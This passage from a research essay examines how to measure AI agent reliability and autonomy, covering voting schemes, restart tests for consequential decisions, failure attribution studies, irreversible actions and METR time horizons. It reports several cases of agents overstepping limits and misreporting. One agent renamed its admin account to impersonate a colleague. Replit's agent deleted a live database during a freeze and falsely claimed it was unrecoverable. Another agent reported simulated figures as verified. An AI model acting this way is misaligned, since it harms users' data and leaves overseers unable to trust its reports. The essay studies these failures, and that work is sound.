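Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, the system would make about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle and have practically no chance of a perfect solution. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of a perfect solution is 99.9%. In the recovery formula, e is still 0.1%, but voting repairs all but about one error in a million. In the actual run, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

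Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for each move twice and found none that it got wrong both times. The full run had a few harder cases, including a move that needed 18 votes. But Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped with the running total. One likely reason is that all the votes came from a model reading the same history, with the same errors in it.

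Few real tasks suit this method. Someone has to know in advance how to divide the task, and here the researchers also supplied the strategy. They say they tested execution but not insight, the ability to work out how to solve a problem. The model needs to know only the current position of the disks, not the earlier moves, but a half-finished software project rarely has such a short description. It is also easy to tell whether two moves are the same, while two good designs for a program may have little in common. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet known which tasks can't easily be divided this way.

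*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applied a similar idea to MD5, a fingerprinting algorithm. A model carried out the algorithm over 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier ones, and repeated sampling made the arithmetic reliable. The paper presents this as evidence that compounding errors don't rule out long tasks. But MD5 also has a fixed procedure and an exact answer, so it doesn't test whether voting would help an agent that has to decide what to do.

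Like copying the 400 invoices, the puzzle is a long task for a person but a short one for an agent that can run code. A person moving one disk per second would need about 291 hours, or seven working weeks. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one short program could solve it.

### When error opportunities predict failure

The number of error opportunities predicts failure well when the steps are similar, the agent can't check its work and any mistake spoils the result. The running-total task nearly meets these conditions for models that answer without reasoning, though their error rate rises as they go. Even then, the count is useful only together with the model's error rate, since GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

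When an agent can test its work and try again, it is better to count uncorrected errors than steps. More steps may even help, because they give the agent time to fix mistakes and finish, as when Jang and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.6's step limit.

However, researchers can't count uncorrected errors until the run is over. To predict success in advance, they need separate estimates of how often an agent makes errors and how often it repairs them, and human time provides neither. Planting errors, as Serval did, is a direct way to measure repairs.

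## Which decisions settle whether a run fails?

Some decisions matter far more than others, so the number of error opportunities can be a poor guide to decision depth. Suppose that a task has 50 steps and any mistake is fatal. An agent gets 47 of the steps right 99.9% of the time and the other three right 80% of the time. Its chance of success is

0.999⁴⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.954 × 0.512 ≈ 0.49

If risk is measured as the negative logarithm of the success rate, the 47 safe steps contribute 0.047 and the three risky ones 0.669, or about 93% of the total. Making the safe steps perfect would raise the success rate only from 49% to 51%, while making the risky steps as safe as the others would raise it to 95%. These figures would be the same whether a person needed a minute or an hour for each risky step.

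### How to test a decision

To find out whether a decision is consequential, researchers can go back to it and see what happens if the agent chooses differently:

1. Restore the run to the moment before the choice, including the files and the text the agent had read.
2. Ask the agent for its next action about 20 times, and keep the actions that differ in substance.
3. Carry out each of these actions in a separate copy of the run, and let the same agent try to finish the task from there many times.
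4. Compare the success rates. The decision is consequential if they differ by more than a cut-off chosen in advance, such as 20 percentage points.

The alternatives should be ones the agent might choose, because almost any step can ruin a run if the agent does something absurd, such as deleting the project. In the 50-step example, asking the agent for an action 20 times would produce at least one mistake 99% of the time at a risky step and 2% of the time at a safe one. The test would pick out the three risky steps and, on average, about one of the 47 safe ones. An agent that got each of the 50 steps right 99.9% of the time would face almost no consequential decisions on the same task, so the count depends on the agent as well as the task.

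The test requires many continuations. With 50 for each of two actions, the smallest difference in success rate that can be distinguished from chance is about 20 percentage points when success rates are near 50%. Testing all 50 steps this way takes 5,000 continuations. Halving the cut-off to 10 points quadruples the number to 20,000.

### Cliffs and erosion in coding runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a version of this test that takes less compute on SWE-bench Verified. They restarted an agent from many points in its own failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded, rather than trying particular alternatives. If the agent succeeds less often from just after a step than from just before it, the action it took at that step was worse than its average action from that point. In one run, the agent's success rate fell from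 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when it searched the code and turned to the wrong class.

The researchers started with eight continuations at widely spaced points and added more where the success rate fell. Even so, each failed run needed 331 continuations on average.

In most of the failed runs examined, no single decision settled the outcome. Of 47 failed runs by a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, 17 were "cliffs", in which a single drop in the chance of success accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance of success eroded over several steps. A smaller Qwen model had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions.

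The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. These locations are approximate. When the researchers simulated their procedure on their measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

The number of consequential decisions also depends heavily on how far the success rate must fall for a decision to count. Shen and colleagues tested 95 steps that AI judges had labelled as an agent's first mistake. The success rate fell at 31 of them, but by 20 percentage points or more at only four. Some of the small falls are probably noise.

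The count depends strongly on which agent attempts the task. The larger model solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts, and the smaller one solved only 14 that consistently. If an agent solves a task every time, none of the choices it plausibly makes there can be consequential for it. The test also finds no consequential choices on tasks that an agent never solves, which numbered 28 for the larger model and 65 for the smaller one.

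### Ways the test can mislead

A restarted agent sometimes succeeds by luck, whatever the researchers changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore compares each replacement action with a control that repeats the agent's original action. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the original action, the agents succeeded 28% of the time, so without the control a useless correction would have seemed to fix some of the failures.

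One of their runs also shows that a failure need not have a single decisive step. The agent had to work out a customer's compensation for late deliveries and send an email about it, but the email was missing or incomplete. Most of the AI models that diagnosed the failure replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then typically succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the control. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, after which the agent succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none for the control. Five continuations are too few to be sure about the earlier step, but either correction alone may have been enough.

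The restored copy may also differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 behaved differently from the original, and with a 20% rate, 20 did, because the saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence. Copies of the same state behaved the same way, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The final results did not change in these cases, but they could in others.

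Finally, changing one decision at a time can miss a mistake that would have been fatal on its own. If an earlier mistake has already ruined the run, correcting only the later one makes no difference. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who achieve something together. Here the players are steps, and each step's share is its average effect over the different orders in which one could change the steps.

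### What people label as the decisive step

Researchers more often locate the decisive step by reading a finished run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language agents work together on research questions. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, and labels the earliest one if there are several. Because this definition assumes that every later action is also right, it doesn't show how much the correction would have helped the agent that was actually running.

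The annotators also relied on their own judgment of what would have happened and did not rerun anything. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed.

Annotators working independently agree only moderately on which step decided a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), their Krippendorff's alpha before conferring was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) let three annotators each mark several steps per run. All three marked the same step in only 16% of cases, and 56% of the marked steps were marked by just one person.

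AI judges have become better at matching such labels. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 picked the labelled step 14% of the time. On the runs in *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 picked it 45% of the time, and newer models about half the time. But the labelled step may not be where the run went wrong. Shen and colleagues tested 162 labels from four AI judges, and only 7 fell where the success rate dropped most. At 66% of the labels, the rate did not drop at all. A human annotator did little better, since there was no drop at five of the ten labels tested. The researchers calculated that restarting the agent where an AI judge saw the first mistake would lower its expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest judges also found mistakes in most successful runs.

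Some failures may have no decisive step to label. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failed runs by customer-service agents for an action that made the goal impossible to reach. They found one in only 11%. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded, and the label marked the point where it gave up. The share of runs with such an action varied from 36% on airline tasks to 2% on retail tasks, even for the same model.

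### Faults that enter early

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looks for the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. It covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, and 88 of those runs come from Who&When. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the fault entered, how it spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came another two-thirds of a run later. In the Who&When runs, where people had labelled the decisive step, the fault entered before that step in 37 cases, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. When the fault entered earlier, the agent's plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the labelled step. A run with many visible mistakes may therefore contain only one consequential decision,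 which was to accept a wrong assumption.

In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Even when agents changed their plans, they tended to keep the belief that had caused the trouble.

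These findings depend on an AI annotator, and no person has yet checked a sample of its records. The step it marked as the fault was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. Most of the runs were short. The median length was nine steps in 59 of them, so a fault 18% of the way through would come at about the second step. The study also includes only failed runs. Agents may ignore contrary evidence just as often in runs that succeed, and if so, ignoring it would not explain the failures.

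The study also found a problem with the Who&When labels. In 26 of the 58 runs by the dataset's hand-built system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had given. The labels attribute the failure to a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs.

### Early errors and late symptoms

One study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes successful runs and has much longer failures. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. The agents combined seven models, mostly from 2025, with three scaffolds.

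The failed runs had a median of 27 steps. The researchers marked three points in each one:

| Point in the run | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the decisive error | 7 |
| The agent can no longer recover | About 12 |
| The first visible sign of the error appears | About 16 |

In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the right place and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

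False assumptions like this one caused 31% of the decisive errors, more than any other type, and missing knowledge caused 24%. The point of no recovery is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues saw only that the agent did not recover in that run and did not restart agents from that point to see whether they could. Their two annotators agreed closely on all three points, but both started from the same AI-written draft, which may have increased their agreement.

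Shen and colleagues, who did restart their agents, also found that the biggest losses came early. This supports the general pattern but doesn't confirm the label on any particular run.

The successful runs help to distinguish decisions where an agent can make an error from decisions that settle the outcome. In 71% of them, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Successful and failed runs showed visible signs of error about equally often, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and in only 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible. Responding may have saved the successful runs, or the signs may have been easier to understand on easier tasks.

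### Which decisions need deliberation?

A decision can settle a run and still be easy to make. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which decisions a model can make quickly, without writing out its reasoning. They gave 30 models about 92,000 questions with fixed answer options, and also ran models through simulated environments where each choice affected the next situation.

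Quick decisions were almost as good as deliberate ones for sorting and retrieving information. The best quick-decision model correctly answered 77.1% of the questions about filtering, grouping and ranking, compared with 77.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers. The gap was about 13 points for questions about code and for forecasts, such as which energy price will rise most over 90 days. Some of that gap may come from Opus 5.5's broader knowledge rather than its reasoning. In a fairer comparison within a single model, reasoning first raised Qwen3.8-27B's overall accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%.

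Accuracy on single decisions was a poor guide to success on whole tasks. Three models each chose correctly on 67.8% of recorded agent steps, but completed 5.7%, 17.4% and 26.5% of the tasks in the simulated environments. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted missing answers as errors. The two more successful models gave no answer to about 13% of the recorded steps, but almost always answered in the environments. These two models still differed by nine percentage points in task completion.

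Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because a wrong choice changes every later situation. Such a gap could also arise if some decisions matter more than others. Suppose only three decisions in a 50-step task affect the outcome, and three agents each get 90% of their decisions right on average. An agent that is equally likely to err on every decision succeeds 73% of the time (0.9³). One that never errs on the three important decisions always succeeds, and one that gets each of them wrong half the time succeeds 12.5% of the time. *System1-Arena* did not measure how much each decision affected the outcome, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

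### Can anyone count them before a run?

Researchers can measure human time before any agent attempts a task. Whoever writes the task could also list its important choices in advance, as with the six choices in the settings task, but the list would miss many of the places where agents go wrong. In 81% of the runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the largest drop came while the agent was only reading. Reading made up 75% of all steps, so the type of action barely helps predict where the largest drop will come.

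Catching a decisive error during a run is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues used an AI monitor to check whether unfinished runs were already beyond recovery. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures in advance. Monitors did much better in the simulated shop, where Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 of 62 runs heading for failure and only 2 of 25 heading for success. However, Canale and Soulis had chosen failures that the agents repeated, which are probably easier to recognise than occasional slips.

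It may be better to count consequential decisions with a reference agent, much as METR uses the times of reference people. Researchers could run this agent on each task several times, apply the test and publish the average count before anyone tries a new agent. This would take about 226,000 continuations for three failed runs on each of METR's 228 tasks, at 331 continuations per run. By comparison, METR does 1,368 runs for each agent it rates, at six attempts per task.

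The count might also be of little use for a different agent. Human time has a similar problem, since contractors and maintainers can take very different amounts of time to make the same fix. But human time stays the same when a new model appears, while the count may change because the new model always gets right some decisions that were consequential for the reference agent.

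## Why count irreversible actions separately?

The test for a consequential decision compares success rates, so it can miss a choice that does damage without affecting whether the task succeeds. For example, an agent could email a customer list to the wrong company and still finish its task. A failed task can do less harm than this. If an agent writes a broken program in a test copy and gives up, its owner loses only some time and computing.

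Irreversible actions also matter because the harm they can do has little to do with how long a task takes. If people can redo the work, the loss from a failed run is roughly the time needed to do it again, plus the delay. For the 400 invoices, that is eight hours of a clerk's time. In the settings task, releasing the payments takes the agent one step, and the possible loss depends on how much money is waiting to go out.

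*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes three good outcomes. An agent can complete the task, complete it while taking only authorised actions, or stop safely, for example by asking a person for help. A benchmark that checks only the final result gives the first two the same score, and it gives zero both to an agent that stops safely and to one that fails after destroying something.

### Ninety-eight actions, two changes

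The same paper describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory. It then sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and the agent never copied the repository or changed the name back.

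The agent took 98 actions but changed only two things outside itself, the account name and the colleague's inbox. If it had stopped as soon as it sent the message, the run would have been about a sixth as long and had the same effects.

An administrator could restore the old name in seconds, so the rename was reversible, but it was probably still the more serious change. The task gave the agent no authority to edit user accounts, and in a real company people might have trusted messages from the false Alex Turner. The message to a colleague was irreversible once read, but it contained a harmless question. A count of irreversible actions would include the message and leave out the rename.

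The agent could also have succeeded and left the same damage. Suppose it had renamed its account and then written to the real Turner, who replied. It might then have copied the repository, started the server and passed a check of both, while its account still had the wrong name.

Published collections of failed runs contain little evidence about such side effects. In 92 of the 95 failures that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed, the agents touched no shared or outside system.

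### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using the agent to build an app. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr later wrote that he had spent nine days and more than 100 hours on the project and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

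The agent told Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and that Replit could not restore the database. Lemkin tried anyway, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY he reported that "the rollback did work". The deletion was therefore reversible, but an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes "permanent data loss".

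Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from those holding live data. The Stack, a technology news site, dismissed the affair as a social media storm, citing Masad's statement that Replit had backups and a one-click restore.

That is a fair judgment of the final damage, but Lemkin recovered the data only because he tried something the agent had told him was impossible. If he had believed the agent, the loss might have been permanent even though a backup existed. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

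### Restorable, repairable and permanent

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) classifies the effects of agents' actions as reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, compensatable if someone can repair the damage at a cost, and irreversible if neither is possible.

| Degree | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Deleting a file that has a backup | Only the time spent restoring it |
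| Repairable at a cost | Paying the wrong supplier | Fees, delay and the risk that the supplier keeps the money |
| Permanent | Sending a secret to someone who reads it | The full damage |

Paying the wrong supplier counts as an irreversible action here, because a refund is a new payment that does not erase the old one and can itself fail. *UndoBench* uses "irreversible" more narrowly, for effects that nobody can compensate for.

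An effect can become harder to reverse over time. A deleted file can be restored until its last backup expires, and a payment may be easy to cancel until the bank processes it. A mistake noticed within an hour can therefore be much easier to undo than the same mistake noticed a month later.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Developers often save an agent's state so that they can restart it after a failure. The saved state contains the text the agent has read and perhaps its files, but the record of a payment is at the bank. Restoring the agent to a point before the payment erases its memory of paying but doesn't reverse the payment, so the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payments after this kind of restoration.

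Ordinary software avoids duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiving service can ignore a second request with the same key. This is less reliable with a language agent, because the model writes the request from scratch when it retries. If it words the second request slightly differently, the software may give it a different key, and the service will treat it as new.

An agent can also pay twice without a restart. Suppose it renews a subscription for $1,200, and the payment service charges the account but the confirmation is lost. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer pays $2,400.

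Sah and colleagues tested this kind of fault with two small open models on 12 office and computing tasks. They ran each trial twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation, for 2,880 pairs. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs. Where the normal run succeeded, they completed only 47% of the matching runs with the fault. When the software simply repeated the failed request, it duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials.

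Unique keys eliminated the duplicate subscription charges, which occurred in 60% of trials without them. But only three of the 12 services recognised the keys, and on five of the others every trial produced a duplicate. The same retry can therefore be harmless or expensive, depending on the service.

The researchers introduced a fault in every trial, so the 53% does not estimate how often agents cause duplicates in practice. Stronger models have the problem too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another benchmark, LIMBO, in which frontier models duplicated a change in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first request was still in progress or arrived again.

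### How often do agents act irreversibly?

The best public figures on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude. Claude classified each call using the surrounding instructions and conversation. Anthropic's researchers did not read the calls, to protect customers' privacy.

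Claude scored each call's risk from 1, for no consequences if something went wrong, to 10, for possible substantial harm. It scored autonomy similarly, from following explicit instructions to operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than as absolute measurements. Claude also judged whether each action was reversible, whether the agent had safeguards, and whether a person was involved.

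About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

Risk and irreversibility differ in this data. Deploying fixes to live web applications had a higher average risk score (3.6) than trading cryptocurrency independently (2.2), even though a team can often restore the previous version of an application and a completed trade is hard to reverse. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest tool calls were security tests.

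Many runs can include an irreversible action even when few calls are irreversible. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 calls would contain at least one irreversible action, since 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ is 0.55. The real share could be much lower because irreversible actions may be concentrated in certain runs, with some agents emailing customers and others only editing code. Anthropic couldn't measure the share of runs because it had no reliable way to group API calls into runs. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample.

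Using a model to classify calls adds more uncertainty, especially because irreversible ones are so rare. If Claude mistook 0.8% of reversible calls for irreversible ones, it would report a share of 0.8% even if there were no irreversible calls. It could also miss irreversible calls. Whether a deletion is permanent depends on backups that the conversation may never mention, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether a database it had just deleted could be recovered. A call that runs a program to send a thousand emails also counts as only one call in the sample.

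The figures for human involvement are probably too high. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was almost always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. But some customers may review an agent's work later, outside the conversation, which would make the figures too low. Even if the 73% figure is accurate, people may not be checking the irreversible calls, which are few enough to fall entirely within the other 27%.

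### Adding up the expected loss

A count treats a harmless message and a ruinous payment alike. A simple improvement is to weight each irreversible action by its likely cost. The expected loss from a run, L, is

L = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

in which

- n is the number of irreversible actions the agent could take;
- p is the probability that the agent takes a given action wrongly and nobody stops it;
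- c is the average cost of that mistake, including repairs and any damage that remains.

Suppose that the shop from the settings task lets an agent do three irreversible things in a day:

| Action | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release payments to suppliers | 0.5% | $40,000 | $200 |
| Email customers about prices | 2% | $1,500 | $30 |
| Delete old logs that have no backup | 10% | $50 | $5 |
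| Total | | | $235 |

The agent also does the invoices, which it fails to finish 20% of the time. When it fails, a clerk redoes them in eight hours at $30 an hour, which costs $240. The expected cost of failure is therefore 20% of $240, or $48. Releasing the payments is a single step, but its expected loss is about four times that of the invoices, which take a person a full day.

Now suppose a manager reviews the payments before the agent releases them and catches 90% of the mistakes. The expected loss on the payments falls to $20 and the total to $55. The agent still takes three irreversible actions, and its time horizon is unchanged.

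Unlike the formula for completing a chain of steps, this sum doesn't require mistakes to be independent, because expected losses add up even when one false belief causes several errors. But losses of very different sizes can have the same expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $200 million also has an expected loss of $200, and the shop could survive losing $40,000 but not $200 million. The largest plausible loss is therefore worth reporting alongside the expected loss.

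The probabilities are hard to measure because the mistakes that matter most should be rare. An agent that releases payments wrongly 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a mistake. At that error rate, the expected loss on the payments would be $400, twice the figure in the table.

It is also hard to know which actions to include. Nobody planning the repository task would have listed renaming an account, and Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes when the agent deleted his database. The sum should therefore cover every action the agent is able to take, including those the task doesn't call for.

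### Permissions and setting

Including everything the agent is able to do makes the measure depend on permissions more than on the task. Replit now states in its documentation that its agent cannot modify the production database, which holds an app's live data. Someone could give the same agent the same job that Lemkin did, and it could no longer delete the live records directly. (It can still delete a table from the development database, and that change reaches the live one when the user publishes the app.)

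The harm a mistake does also depends on the setting. Small teams can absorb mistakes, whereas a single bad deployment at a company of Amazon's size can affect millions of customers (Fortune, 2026). An agent might take the same action with the same chance of error in both settings, but the expected loss would be far greater at Amazon.

This is a good objection to using irreversible actions to measure task length, because the time a person needs to fix a program doesn't depend on what else an agent has permission to delete. It is a weaker objection to using them to measure autonomy, because autonomy depends on permissions and setting too. Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent without changing its abilities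 or environment.

That essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it act without the user's involvement. By that definition, two agents left alone overnight are equally autonomous even if one summarises the news and the other pays bills. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues account for the difference in what the agents do by scoring impact as well as oversight. They score both from the code that runs the agent, so they can assess it before it does any damage.

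To compare models, researchers would have to keep the setting fixed, for example by giving each model the same permissions in an identical copy of the shop, with simulated customers and money. They could then add up the cost of the damage each model leaves behind, whether or not it completes the task. The result would apply only to that shop and those permissions, so they would need to publish both with the score.

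## Does a longer time horizon mean that agents work with more autonomy?

METR's newest measurements show time horizons still growing fast, mainly on work with checkable answers. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than those in METR's earlier suite. METR had already warned in May that the earlier suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

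Faisal, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The leading models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Thomas Kwa put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months in METR's January note.

At the new rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. A 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, around the middle of 2027. Under the original trend, this would have happened in 2030. The current horizon is less certain than its growth rate. If the 40-hour estimate is off by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

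The update also includes work that needs judgment and gives little quick feedback. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

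Judgment matters a lot for autonomy. A supervisor can make the judgment calls and leave the agent the parts of the work that can be checked, but an agent left alone for a week has to do both.

### Converting hours into decisions

Suppose that a task with a human time of t hours contains N consequential decisions, and that

N = c × t^g

Here c is the number of decisions in a one-hour task, and g sets how quickly that number rises with task length. A task four times as long has four times as many decisions if g is 1, and twice as many if g is 0.5.

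If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. The number of decisions in a task at the horizon then grows by a factor of 2^(gm/D), so it doubles every D/g months. With a D of 3.6 months, hours grow a hundredfold in two years and decisions grow as follows:

| g | Doubling time for decisions | Growth in decisions over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.4 months | 3 times |
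| 0.5 | 7.2 months | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 4.8 months | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.6 months | 100 times |
| 1.25 | 2.9 months | 316 times |

A g above 1 is possible if people spend most of a short task typing and a larger share of a long one making choices. Growth is exponential in every row, so a low g delays agents that can get through a given number of decisions but doesn't rule them out.

The table holds c constant, but newer models may do in one action what older ones did in several. If c halved every year and g were 0.5, the number of decisions would grow 2.5-fold in two years instead of tenfold.

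We can't determine the exponent g from METR's data, because METR doesn't count decisions. The two OSWorld benchmarks offer a hint. Tasks in the second take people about 48 times as long as tasks in the first, and Claude Opus 4.7 took about ten times as many steps on them. Steps are a poor proxy for decisions, but if we used them as one, g would be about 0.6, since 48^0.6 is about 10.

Gus Hamilton's Weibull curves are the other hint about g. If every consequential decision carries the same risk, g equals his k, which was about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even when g is 1.

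If g lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the number of decisions would double every four to six months. That range is a guess, and a single exponent may not fit all task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so g may be close to zero there and higher elsewhere. To measure g, researchers would have to apply the restart test for consequential decisions to one agent on timed tasks of many lengths.

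### Success without help at OpenAI

Evidence from workplaces comes closer to autonomy, because it can record whether a person stepped in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, covers the work that OpenAI's own researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often the agents finished without human intervention:

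| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

METR's formula can turn the table into rough horizons. If a typical task in the first row takes 2.8 hours and one in the second takes 5.7 (the geometric midpoints), the curves that pass through these rates give:

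| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Steepness, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon barely changed. Success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than any in the table, so they could easily be wrong. If they are roughly right, a researcher who can accept failure half the time can hand over much longer tasks than in March, while one who needs four successes in five has gained almost nothing.

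In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works under direction and the 35% counts only runs in which nobody intervened. An agent may get through several days' work if a person corrects it every few hours. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

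About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes also needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), even though AI wrote most of the production code. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. The remaining 12% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of code changes rather than of tasks within one range of lengths, and because a person who gives a one-line hint counts the same as one who rewrites everything.

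### When people choose the tasks

METR gives every model the same tasks, but employees choose which tasks to give agents, and may choose harder ones as agents improve. Success rates can then fall even though agents have become better at both routine and hard tasks. Suppose an agent completes 40% of routine jobs and 10% of hard ones. If nine in ten of its jobs are routine, it completes 37% overall. A later agent completes 70% of routine jobs and 30% of hard ones. If people trust it with more hard jobs, so that nine in ten are now hard, it completes only 34% overall.

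The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because people learn which jobs agents do well and can delegate more of them. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of work, and OpenAI's rates for them stayed fixed at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference code. Increasing the share of monitoring jobs from 40% to 60% would raise the overall rate from 47% to 57%, even if no agent had improved.

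Sorting tasks by human time, as OpenAI did, controls for people delegating longer tasks, but not for people delegating harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, which suggests that the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much they improved. On the other hand, success without intervention also depends on how readily people intervene. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and someone supervising that many may leave an agent to solve a problem that they would once have fixed themselves. If the agent then succeeds, the unassisted success rate rises because the person intervened less.

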